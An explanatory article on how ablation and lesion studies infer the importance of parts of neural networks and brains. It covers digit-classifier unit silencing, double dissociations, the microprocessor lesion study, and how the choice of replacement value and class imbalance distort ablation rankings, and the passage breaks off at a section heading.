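# How ablation ranks the parts of a neural network, and how class size, redundancy and scoring distort the ranking

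## What ablation is and how importance is inferred from it

Ablation means removing or silencing part of a system and measuring what the system can no longer do. The word comes from physiology and surgery, where it means the deliberate destruction of tissue. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought it to computing in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers had built every component of these systems but could not tell how much each one contributed to the result, and removing one was a way to learn. In a neural network, the part is usually a single small element whose behaviour came from training rather than design, and researchers treat the size of the damage as the element's importance. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, calls lost performance after an ablation "a reasonable definition of importance". But damage and importance are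 different things, and inferring importance from damage can go wrong.

A neural network consists of layers of units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum to get its activation. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs fit the desired answers, and the weights are then fixed. A forward pass is a single run of an input from the first layer to the last. In a classifier, the last layer has one unit per category, and the category with the largest output is the answer. Test accuracy is the share of right answers on examples held back from training, and class accuracy is that share among the examples of one category. "Unit" can also mean a larger element, such as a convolutional filter in an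 image network, which responds to one small pattern anywhere in the picture, or an attention head in a language model, which moves information between word positions.

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues used a network small enough to follow by hand. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits on 60,000 images, each 28 × 28 pixels. The network has 784 input units, one per pixel, two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 20 and 10 units, and ten output units, one per digit. It classified 94.64% of 10,000 test images correctly, with accuracy ranging from 91.4% for the digit 8 to 98.4% for the digit 1.

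They then silenced units of the first hidden layer one at a time by setting all 784 of a unit's incoming weights to zero. This makes the unit's weighted sum zero for every image, and since this network has no biases (constants that a unit adds to its sum), its activation is zero too. The other units keep their trained weights, and the second hidden layer computes as before, except that it now receives a constant from the silenced unit. Ablation means replacing a unit's output with a constant, so that it no longer carries any information about the input. The constant can be zero, as here, or an average.

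The ablation effect is the score before minus the score after. With $A$ for the accuracy of the intact network and $A_{-u}$ for its accuracy with unit $u$ silenced,

$$\Delta_u = A - A_{-u}.$$

Silencing unit 12 took accuracy from 94.6% to about 50.1%, an overall drop of 44.5 percentage points. The same subtraction within one class gives the class accuracy drop. Meyes and colleagues describe five units of the first hidden layer in detail:

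| Silenced unit | Overall drop (points) | Where the damage fell |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 lose more than 80 points each, 6 and 8 around 30, the rest under 10 |
| 3 | 25.4 | Most digits lose, but class accuracy for 5 rises by 5.7 |
| 20 | 14.6 | Mainly 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | Almost entirely 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Very little damage |

The procedure is still in use. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) silences each neuron in turn, measures accuracy on a test set, and treats the neurons whose silencing lowers accuracy most as the critical ones.

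### Why silence a unit instead of watching it

Recording units' activations on thousands of images takes less computation than ablating each unit, but it doesn't show whether the network relies on a given unit. Suppose a unit's activation is high on 1s and low on everything else. The network may use this unit to recognise 1s. But the unit may instead detect vertical strokes, which several other units also detect, and the later layers may give its output almost no weight. Its activation would still correlate with the network's answer, because both depend on the image.

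Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe a language model whose activations at some layer accurately predict whether it will refuse a request. Those activations may cause the refusal, or a different concept encoded in earlier layers may cause both, and observation alone cannot separate the two possibilities. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled synthetic tests in which researchers could read a property from a network's internal state with high accuracy although the task did not need it. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, similarly cautions that finding neurons that encode a concept does not show that they matter for performance. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) therefore deletes the property from the network's internal state and measures the effect on the main task.

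When an experimenter silences a unit, its output is fixed and no longer depends on the image, while every other unit in the layer computes what it did before. If the network processes the same 10,000 images with and without the unit, any difference in its answers comes from that one change. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the idea to David Hume and to the philosopher David Lewis, for whom an event E depends causally on C if E would have occurred with C and would not have occurred without it. A clinical trial can't both treat and not treat the same patient, but a network can process the same image both ways with a second forward pass.

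According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), ablation studies try to determine whether a model uses a concept and leave open how. The 44.5 points are therefore good evidence that the later layers use unit 12's output, though the second pass doesn't show how they use it. Meyes and colleagues also suggest that the unit represents features shared across several digits, but they base this on a two-dimensional map of the test images, where most of the newly misclassified digits lie close together.

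### Necessary, sufficient, or worth so many points

Researchers use a number like 44.5 to support the claims that a unit is necessary, that it is sufficient, and that it contributes a certain amount. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) gives everyday examples of the first two. Air is necessary for human life because humans cannot live without it, and being a mammal is sufficient for having a spine because every mammal has one.

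Ablation most directly supports a claim of necessity. With unit 12 silenced, the network gets most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s wrong, so it needs the unit for most of those images. The experiment shows this only for the network as trained and for images like these. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the phrase "necessity on a distribution", where the distribution is the kind of input used in the test. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the network was trained with the unit present. Silencing the unit afterwards shows what this network loses, but not whether a network trained without the unit would have done any worse.

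Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard. They argue that an average effect over many inputs does not establish necessity, because necessity concerns whether the output for a particular input would have been different without the component. Answering that question requires a model of what stays fixed while the component changes. This requirement is hard to meet for claims about "the mechanism" of some behaviour in a large language model. It seems easy to meet for the digit classifier, since the network's own arithmetic determines what stays fixed and anyone can rerun a single image with unit 12 set to zero.

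Ablating a unit cannot show whether that unit is sufficient on its own. In the digit network, removing unit 12 of the first hidden layer does the most damage, yet unit 12 is nearly useless by itself. If every other unit in that layer were silenced, the second hidden layer would receive a single varying number, $a$, which is never negative. Because the network has no biases, each unit in the second hidden layer and each of the ten output units would output $a$ times some constant. A larger $a$ would scale all ten outputs equally without changing which one is largest, so the network would name the same digit for every image that activates unit 12.

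Tests of sufficiency restore a part. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two experiments that copy activations between a run on a clean input, where the model behaves correctly, and a run on a corrupted input, where it does not. Denoising copies a component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the correct behaviour returns, the activation was sufficient to restore it. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the original activation was necessary to maintain it.

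Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Suppose component C works only if it receives signals from both A and B (an AND gate). Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one of them restores nothing because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two signals (an OR gate), denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising only one does no harm. Silencing a unit is similar to noising it, so it identifies the inputs to an AND gate but misses the inputs to an OR gate.

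The 44.5-point drop is the accuracy the network loses when unit 12 is removed and everything else stays in place, not the unit's share of the network's success. If the drops were shares, those of all the units would add up to the network's accuracy. The five drops in the table already add up to 97.5 points, although the network had only 94.6 to lose, and the layer has fifteen more units. Meyes and colleagues found that silencing a unit generally lowered overall accuracy, so the rest are unlikely to bring the total back down. The total is too high because the drops overlap. An image that the network gets right only with both unit 12 and unit 3 in place counts towards the drop of each. Adding up separate drops can also underestimate the combined effect. In the same network, silencing some pairs of units lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their two separate drops.

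Loose wording of this kind is common. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. They attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

### What "unit 12 above unit 6" assumes

We can rank unit 12 above unit 6 without treating 44.5 as a share of anything, and there is some independent support for that ranking. Meyes and colleagues used a standard statistical test to compare the distribution of each unit's incoming weights after training with the random distribution it started from. Training had left the distribution without significant change only for units 6, 11, 13 and 18, whose loss did little harm. The researchers repeated the comparison on twenty more networks with different random starts, 400 units in all, and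 in general the units whose weights had changed more did more damage when silenced. Weights can move individually without changing their overall distribution, so the check is rough, but it makes the gap between units 12 and 6 hard to dismiss as an accident.

Still, getting from "silencing unit 12 costs more" to "unit 12 matters more" takes four premises.

1. The intervention removes the unit's contribution and nothing else. This fails when the substitute value is itself abnormal for the later layers, so that some of the damage comes from the substitute.
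2. The score weights damage as the question requires. This fails when, for instance, overall accuracy hides the ruin of one small class.
3. The scores of different units are on one scale. This fails when a lost point means something different for two units, because they sit in different layers, say, or because one "unit" is really a group of a hundred.
4. Little damage means little contribution. This fails when another unit carries the same contribution and covers the loss.

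Researchers often leave implicit some of the choices that shape an ablation result. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution among them. "Removing" a unit can also mean several things, with different consequences. *ApproxBrain* (2026), on models built from the wiring of nervous systems, distinguishes clamping a neuron's state, blocking its outgoing connections and deleting it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a neutral value for a model's components. This is probably less of a concern in the digit network than elsewhere, because a ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its sum is negative.

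The weighting of damage matters a good deal even when the ten digits are about equally common. Removing unit 19 harms almost entirely the 1s, which make up only about a tenth of the test images. Removing a unit like this can hardly lower overall accuracy by more than ten or twelve points, even if the network depends on it completely for that digit. Overall drop is therefore a poor way to find the units the network needs to recognize a particular digit. The 25.4-point drop from removing unit 3 is a net figure, in which the improvement on 5s offsets some of the losses.

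Scores on one scale also have to be large enough to measure. This is easy when the effects are 44.5 and 1.4 points on 10,000 images, but it is a severe problem in large models. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, silenced neurons in a language model with 1.5 billion weights and 8,960 such neurons per layer, and measured the change in the model's loss (its prediction error) on its own reasoning text. The median effect of a single neuron was $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$, about a quarter of the $10^{-4}$ that numerical rounding alone could produce. Ranking the neurons separately on two halves of the data gave a rank correlation of 0.059, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The two rankings agreed well, at 0.781, only with groups of about a hundred neurons. A list of that model's neurons ordered by single ablation effect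 would be almost entirely noise, though it would look like any other ranking.

The large drop for unit 12 may overstate its importance if the substitute value did some of the harm, but the substitute would have to account for more than forty points to put units 12 and 6 in the wrong order. The small drop for unit 6 may understate its importance if another component can do the same job. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosophy of causation: Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is taken away, so by the logic of single ablations neither rock did anything. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes the same point about networks: when silencing a component does no damage, that alone does not show that the component is unimportant,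 and more careful measurement would not change this. Unit 6's nearly unchanged weights are a reason to think its small drop is accurate, while the 1.4 points are only weak evidence by themselves.

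## What lesion studies of the brain can infer

Neuroscientists were inferring function from damage long before anyone trained a neural network. A lesion is damaged or silenced nervous tissue. According to *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, lesions were historically one of the few sources of evidence about what parts of the human brain do. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had understood speech but could hardly produce any. He found damage in the left frontal lobe and connected that region with speaking. Most of the later human cases came from strokes, injuries and operations. In animals, experimenters can now switch off chosen cells with light or drugs.

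*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) describes the reasoning behind most lesion studies. The researcher damages one element at a time and, if a behaviour suffers, concludes that the element contributes to it. Brain scans show which regions are active during a task, but an active region may have no effect on the result. Researchers therefore still trust lesion evidence on questions of cause, and ablation has the same advantage over recording activity in artificial networks.

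### Single and double dissociation

A patient known as KT could read aloud all regular words (those that follow the usual spelling rules, such as "tint") and all made-up words, such as "wint", but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint". When damage leaves a patient much better at one task than at another, psychologists call the pattern a single dissociation. KT may have lost a part of the brain that handles irregular words, or irregular words may simply be harder, in which case any damage to a single reading system would affect them first.

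Another patient, WB, had the opposite problem, reading 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Difficulty alone cannot explain both patients, because whichever task is harder, one of them did it well while failing the easier one. Two opposite single dissociations like these form a double dissociation, in which a lesion to region $i$ impairs behaviour $X$ and spares $Y$, while a lesion to region $j$ impairs $Y$ and spares $X$. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* traces the inference from this pattern to separate modules back to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber in 1955. For reading, the inference supported the dual-route model, in which one module looks up whole words and another applies spelling rules. On this account, KT had lost the look-up module and WB the rule module.

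A double dissociation is evidence for separate systems only if the patients' scores cross over, with each patient outscoring the other on one task. Suppose two tasks draw on one resource. Performance on task 1 stays perfect until half the resource is gone and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. A mildly injured patient will do better on task 1 than on task 2, and a severely injured patient will do the reverse. That looks like a double dissociation, though there is only one system, and the mildly injured patient outscores the other on both tasks. KT's and WB's scores do cross over, since each was far better than the other on one task. Even so, Bullinaria notes that the same data fit modules arranged in series as well as in parallel, so they don't show how the modules are connected.

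### Distant effects, and a second lesion that undoes the first

A lesion can stop undamaged tissue from working. Neurons that have lost their input from the injured region may become less active, and the patient then loses abilities that depend on those neurons. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow named this effect diaschisis in 1914.

Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, examined how a lesion's effects on connected regions can mislead researchers about what each region does. They simulated damage to a network modelled on the connections between the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the thalamus, a relay deep inside it. They calculated how much activity each part lost, then applied every type of inference that researchers had used to assign functions to structures. All of them, including double dissociation,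 readily led to the wrong structures. For example, if region B performs a function but depends on input from region A, a lesion to A can abolish the function while a lesion elsewhere spares it, and a researcher may then credit A.

Defenders of the method reply partly by citing the first imaging studies of diaschisis, in the late 1970s, which found that it contributed to patients' deficits after damage below the cortex but only rarely after damage to the cortex itself. Other researchers treat the distant effects as data. In lesion network mapping, which *Characterization of structural and functional network organization after focal prefrontal lesions* describes, they take patients with similar symptoms but differently placed lesions, lay the lesions over a map of a healthy brain's connections, and look for a network that the lesions share. Critics reply that the maps for very different disorders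 look alike, perhaps because the technique keeps finding the best-connected hubs, and the dispute continues. Even with better maps, the effects may be hard to foresee. Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*, describe the disturbances after a lesion as depending on its site "sensitively, often unpredictably".

In the 1960s James Sprague removed visual cortex from one side of cats' brains, which left the cats unresponsive to objects on the opposite side. When he then damaged the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, on the intact side, the cats began to turn towards those objects again. A common explanation for this result, known as the Sprague effect, is that the intact side had been inhibiting the injured side. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that the first lesion alone seems to be compelling evidence that the behaviour depends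 on the damaged region, but the second shows that the animal can manage at least partly without it.

Fakhar and Hilgetag found a similar paradox in an artificial network small enough to lesion exhaustively. The network plays the arcade game Space Invaders and scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. Silencing its neuron 0, which removes all eleven of the neuron's connections, did no real harm. Yet when they cut connections one at a time, the most damaging cut was to one of those eleven, a loop that feeds neuron 0's output back to itself. Removing the other ten connections as well therefore undid the harm. Presumably neuron 0 sends misleading signals without its loop, and these harm the network more than losing the neuron does. The researchers kept the weights fixed throughout, so relearning cannot explain the result.

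Young and colleagues studied a simple network that reproduces a case like Sprague's, in which normal orienting is lost after a lesion and then paradoxically returns. Because they had defined function exactly and knew the connections, they could infer from the lesion effects which structures contributed to which functions. They stress that knowing the connections is necessary but not sufficient. Their demonstration also depends on a complete wiring diagram, which nobody has for a human patient. Fakhar and Hilgetag recommend lesioning elements in combination as well as singly.

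### Recovery and spare capacity

Psychologists often test patients weeks or months after an injury, when the brain has had time to change. Bullinaria notes that patients often improve rapidly at first. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph studied how such recovery affects dissociations by damaging an artificial reading network and then retraining it with the standard training method. Immediately after the damage, the network showed only a small version of the pattern seen in patients like KT, who have trouble with irregular words, especially uncommon ones. Retraining turned this small difference into a strong dissociation. A psychologist who tested only the retrained network would have attributed this dissociation to the lesion, although it came largely from the recovery.

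Recovery does not necessarily distort the evidence, though. The networks that Bullinaria studied learn regular and frequent words first and lose them last, so relearning from the original examples should strengthen the existing pattern rather than reverse it. A rehabilitation programme with very different examples could change the pattern. Bullinaria advises comparing patients and models at the same stage of recovery. Testing patients as early as possible would limit the effect of reorganisation on the results, but diaschisis affects early tests most, so no test date avoids both problems.

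A function can also survive damage because more than one structure can support it, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. In a well-known case from the 1950s, the surgeon William Scoville removed the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe, from both sides of the patient H.M.'s brain, and H.M. suffered a profound loss of memory. Patients who had lost the hippocampus on only one side had relatively mild memory deficits. Schapiro and colleagues recount that Scoville published his findings partly because they contradicted what surgeons expected from earlier operations. Ranking brain structures by the damage from one-sided removals would have placed the hippocampus far too low.

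People with similar damage can also differ. Barrett, in *Interpreting research on brain lesions*, discusses identical twins with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition that can destroy the amygdala, and suggests that one twin's brain may have reorganised to compensate. She also warns that when a lesion does reduce a function, the region may be only one necessary part of a larger network. Researchers who defend lesion evidence answer that degeneracy can be detected by studying people with several lesions, differences between people, and scans of patients who have recovered. H.M.'s case supports them, since evidence from a further lesion corrected the conclusion drawn from the earlier ones.

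### Double dissociations in networks without modules

The objections so far concern whether a lesion's effects identify the right location. David Plaut challenged the inference from a double dissociation to separate modules. The human evidence came from two patients. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) examines how damage to a single network, which Plaut had built with Tim Shallice, could produce both patterns.

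The network turns a word's spelling into its meaning and the meaning into a pronunciation. Its vocabulary is 40 words, half of them concrete and half abstract, in visually similar pairs such as TART and TACT. It represents a meaning as a pattern of activation over 98 feature units, and concrete words have more features than abstract ones. A direct pathway runs from the spelling through a hidden layer to the meaning. Ten "clean-up" units then exchange signals with the meaning units to bring an approximate meaning closer to the exact one. The network's designers did not reserve any part of it for concrete or abstract words.

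After the experimenters removed a fifth of the connections from the spelling units to the hidden layer, the network read 53% of concrete words and 25% of abstract words. After they removed 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it read 28% of concrete words and 43% of abstract words. Concrete words have rich meanings that engage the clean-up units strongly, so the network reads them better than abstract words when the direct pathway is damaged. Abstract words engage the clean-up units weakly, so losing much of the clean-up affects them less. This reversal appeared only after severe damage, and milder damage to the same connections affected both kinds of word about equally.

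Plaut also looked at how much the effects varied between lesions of equal size. Malharin and Magnuson (2023) report in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network* that random damage to either pathway of his network could produce either deficit. This is a problem for case studies, because a double dissociation needs only one patient of each kind, and two patients with damage to the same pathway can show opposite deficits if chance decides which connections a lesion hits. Malharin and Magnuson then tried a simpler network with one set of units for a word's sound and one for its meaning. They trained ten networks from different random starting weights, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Removing connections between the sound and meaning units produced double dissociations at every severity, while removing connections among the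 meaning units impaired only concrete words.

Bullinaria replies to Plaut that the two sides mostly disagree about the word "module". He argues that the direct pathway and the clean-up units contribute to different degrees to concrete and abstract words, so damage to them has different effects, and someone could reasonably call them modules. He would rather everyone avoided the term. His reply seems right about Plaut's averaged results, but it gives up much of the traditional inference, which would be that one module serves concrete words and another serves abstract words. Neither of the places that Plaut damaged fits that description.

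Bullinaria has a stronger objection to demonstrations in small networks. If a layer has few units, each may carry so much of the output that it acts as a module by itself, and a random lesion can then produce a dissociation in any direction. When he and Nick Chater enlarged their networks, these double dissociations disappeared and only single dissociations remained, with regular items more robust than irregular ones. Bullinaria estimates that a model may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid this artefact. Plaut's network had ten units in each hidden and clean-up layer, so the variation between his individual lesions may be partly due to its size, though Bullinaria does not use this to explain the difference between the two pathways.

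Chater argues that even a single dissociation can be a powerful constraint if a whole class of models cannot reproduce it, though he accepts that a double dissociation is no general proof of modules. For example, Bullinaria could damage networks with a single reading route until they made errors like KT's, but he could not make them lose the ability to read made-up words while still reading real ones, as WB did. On this view, researchers should build each candidate model, damage it, and reject those that never fail in the way the patient does. This is probably the strongest defence of dissociations, and it does not require a rule for inferring a part directly from a deficit.

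### Every transistor in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers understand completely. They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. A nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. Another team had reconstructed the chip's wiring from microscope photographs, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 of its transistors, the switches that do the computing. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

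They lesioned every transistor, one at a time, by forcing its input high, which leaves the switch permanently on. Then they started each game and counted it as lost if the system didn't get far enough to draw the first frame.

| Games lost when one transistor fails | Number of transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| None | 1,565 | 45% |

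(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly off.)

By the usual logic of lesion studies, each of the 186 transistors is necessary for only one game, and Jonas and Kording jokingly suggest that the chip may contain a Donkey Kong transistor or a Space Invaders transistor. One of each would make a double dissociation. But they call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions, such as full adders (circuits that add binary digits). The chip went on sale in 1975, before any of the three games existed, so its designers cannot have made a transistor for any of them. A transistor can matter to only one game because that game happens to depend on an operation that the others can do without. A different set of games would give a different list of such transistors.

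Donkey Kong does fail to start without certain transistors, but it doesn't follow that those transistors are for Donkey Kong. That supposed function comes entirely from the experimenter's choice of tests. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code the processor was running, for instance by making it repeat a single arithmetic operation. Knowing beforehand that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have searched for them. Lesioning a large component, such as the separate graphics chip, might locate broad functions, but they consider this only the beginning of understanding. Recording transistor activity could also mislead, since five transistors whose switching closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen had no direct role in setting it.

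Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game, so some of the 1,565 "harmless" transistors may matter later in play. Their lesions also left a transistor stuck on, which may disturb its neighbours as well as remove its own contribution. Neither limitation justifies inferring that a transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong because its lesion stops only that game.

Whether the lesson applies to the brain is harder to judge. Jonas and Kording advise scepticism about generalising, since neurons have far more inputs than transistors and brains are more redundant and robust. A neuropsychologist could add that clinical lesions destroy whole regions, which may be more specialised than single transistors. But many of the differences should make the chip easier to study than the brain. It is deterministic, it has only one type of transistor, and the experimenters had access to every transistor.

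### What carries over to artificial networks

Strokes destroy neighbouring brain regions together, which misleads any method that considers one region at a time. Someone who ablates an artificial network can avoid this problem by silencing exactly one unit and leaving every other weight unchanged. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) measured the error in stroke data in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, using the lesions of 581 patients mapped onto 41 brain areas. They invented a function that depended on one area and computed the score each patient would have had. Two standard methods that examine areas separately credited several areas that had no role in the function, even after correcting for lesion size.

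Ablations are also repeatable and reversible. A neurologist rarely has test results from before the injury and can't undo it to test a different one in the same patient. Meyes and colleagues could measure their digit network's accuracy before and after each ablation, and restoring the weights brings back the original network exactly. An experimenter can also make both lesions needed for a double dissociation in the same network, instead of comparing two patients. Networks don't recover unless someone retrains them, so in Fakhar and Hilgetag's experiments, as in the digit network, the measured loss reflects the ablation without any later recovery.

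Even when the weights are fixed, later units receive altered input on the same forward pass and respond to it, so almost every ablation causes a kind of diaschisis. The experimenter can measure this by comparing every later activation with and without the silenced unit. But the Space Invaders loop shows that single lesions can be hard to interpret even with complete access.

The Donkey Kong problem also applies to artificial networks. Silencing unit 19 of the digit network harms recognition of almost only the 1s, just as some transistors affect only one game. The unit may detect a stroke that few other digits depend on, and the experimenter chose the ten digits as the behaviours to test. Plaut's argument applies directly, since he made it with an artificial network. If silencing one unit mainly harms recognition of cats and silencing another mainly harms recognition of dogs, it does not follow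 that the network has a cat module and a dog module.

Neuropsychologists can compare lesions across patients because people's brains have roughly the same layout. Two networks trained from different random weights have no such correspondence, so unit 12 in one may have nothing in common with unit 12 in the other. Bullinaria's warning about size also applies to the digit network. Its first hidden layer has only 20 units, so a single unit can act almost as a module, and the 44.5-point drop from removing unit 12 is partly due to the layer's small size. In a layer with thousands of units, removing any one of them may have little visible effect.

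## The value that replaces a silenced unit

Each layer of an artificial network needs a number from every unit before it, so anyone who silences a unit has to choose a number to put in its place. Meyes and colleagues used zero in their digit network. Other researchers use an average, a value from another input, or a constant computed for the purpose. The first premise behind ranking unit 12 above unit 6 is that the intervention removes a unit's contribution and nothing else. Whether that is true depends on the value chosen.

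### Four kinds of ablation

Write $u(x)$ for the normal output of unit $u$ on input $x$, $M(x)$ for the network's output, and $M(x; a)$ for its output when the experimenter fixes the unit at the value $a$ and changes nothing else. The four common kinds of ablation are:

- Zero ablation computes $M(x; 0)$.
- Mean ablation computes $M(x; \bar{u})$, where $\bar{u} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} u(x_i)$ is the unit's average output over $n$ inputs.
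- Resample ablation computes $M(x; u(x'))$, where $x'$ is another input drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation computes $M(x; a^*)$, where $a^*$ is the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} L\big(M(x_i; a),\, M(x_i)\big)$$

Here $L$ measures how far the output of the ablated network is from the output of the intact one.

None of these four values depends on the current input, so they all remove whatever the unit conveyed about it, but they measure different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average and a deviation from it, $u(x) = \bar{u} + \delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts, so it measures the effect of turning the unit off altogether. Mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, so it measures how much the network depends on the unit's response to differences between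 inputs. Resampling measures how the network performs when the unit responds to the wrong input. Optimal ablation, introduced in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), measures the best performance the network could have reached without the unit's information.

These questions can have different answers even when the experimenter knows exactly how the network works. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a tiny transformer (the type of network behind language models) whose weights came from a compiler instead of training. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an x. It uses one connection, from the input to an attention head, only to learn each character's position. Because positions are the same in every text, resampling that connection swaps in identical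 position information and does no harm, whereas setting it to zero destroys the information.

The connection belongs to the circuit, the set of parts that carries out the task, under zero ablation but not under resampling. Earlier researchers had included it and found that three automatic search methods, all based on resampling, failed to recover the full circuit. When Miller and colleagues excluded it and adapted the methods to work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the replacement value partly defines the task.

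### Lost information and disruption

Suppose an experimenter resamples one unit of a digit classifier, so that on an image of a 7 the unit takes the value it had on an image of a 1. The later layers lose the unit's information about the 7. They also receive a false signal for a 1, which can turn an uncertain answer into a wrong one. Li and Janson call the loss "deletion" and the false signal "spoofing". Spoofing can also produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training, which may make the later layers behave erratically. The measured ablation effect includes all of these, but only the deletion part is evidence about the unit's contribution.

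Li and Janson use optimal ablation to separate the two parts of the damage. Let $g(a)$ be the average damage when the unit is fixed at $a$. Zero ablation does damage $g(0)$, mean ablation does $g(\bar{u})$, and optimal ablation does the minimum, $g(a^*)$. Resampling does the average of $g$ over the values it draws, because the draw is independent of the current input. An average can't be lower than the minimum, so every method does at least as much damage as optimal ablation. Since all of them remove the same information about the input, any excess over $g(a^*)$ must be spoofing. Some spoofing may remain in $g(a^*)$ too, because every possible constant may act as a signal to the later layers.

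Under this argument, a unit's constant output doesn't count toward its contribution. If a unit outputs the same useful number on every input, mean and optimal ablation would give it a score of zero, although deleting it could ruin the network. Zero ablation would detect the damage, which Li and Janson would classify as spoofing. A researcher who wants to shrink a network by deleting units has good reason to count this damage as importance, but one who wants to know how the network distinguishes a 4 from a 9 probably doesn't.

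Optimal ablation also takes more computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that explain how networks work internally, starts from the unit's mean and adjusts the constant for up to 1,000 training steps, stopping early if the error on separate data no longer falls. The search can stop before it reaches the best constant, which makes the measured damage somewhat too high.

A value that is normal for a unit can still produce an abnormal state when combined with the values of other units. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In their example, the outputs of two units, plotted against each other, fall within a circle of radius $r$ for all normal inputs. One input lies at $(r, 0)$ from the centre and another at $(0, r)$. If the experimenter gives the second input the first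 unit's value from the first input, the result is $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the circle. With enough resampling, this happens for nearly every shape except a box whose sides run parallel to the axes. They also found that activations after three popular interventions on real networks differed measurably from natural ones.

An abnormal state doesn't always spoil the experiment. If the next layer's weights cancel the difference, the output is unaffected. The state is harmful when it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) checks for this by recording a component's normal activations and flagging any replacement that lies more than two standard deviations from them. It marks a flagged replacement as harmful if the effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in the model's scores. That last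 step is questionable, since replacing an important component would also have a large effect. The distance threshold would also have to be larger for components with many dimensions, whose ordinary activations already lie far from their average.

### A mean taken over unequal classes

The mean depends on which inputs are averaged and how they are weighted. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on a class with 90% of the data and 0 on a class with the other 10%. Its mean over the dataset is 0.9, but averaging within each class and then across the two classes gives 0.5.

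| Replacement | Value | Shift on the common class | Shift on the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dataset mean | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Class-balanced mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Resampling from the dataset | 1 in 90% of draws, otherwise 0 | 0.1 on average | 0.9 on average |

Mean ablation hardly changes the unit's output on the common class and nearly reverses it on the rare one. Suppose that the network can tell the classes apart only by this unit, and that the next layer answers "common" whenever it receives more than 0.5. The intact network is always right. Replacing the unit's output with the dataset mean or with zero removes the same information, but the effects on accuracy differ. With the mean, the network answers "common" every time and loses 10 points of overall accuracy. With zero, it answers "rare" every time and loses 90.

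The class-balanced mean spreads the shift evenly between the classes, but it is still an abnormal value. The unit never outputs 0.5 or 0.9, and in this network 0.5 lies on the boundary between the two answers. Optimal ablation also depends on the class mix. If damage is the squared shift, the best constant minimises $0.9(1-a)^2 + 0.1a^2$, which gives $a = 0.9$, the dataset mean again. Unequal classes therefore affect the result through both the replacement value and the weight that the score gives each class.

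Even with equal classes, an experimenter has to choose which inputs go into the mean. Miller and colleagues re-examined a well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2 small and found that its score rose steadily with the number of sentences averaged.

### How large the disruption can be

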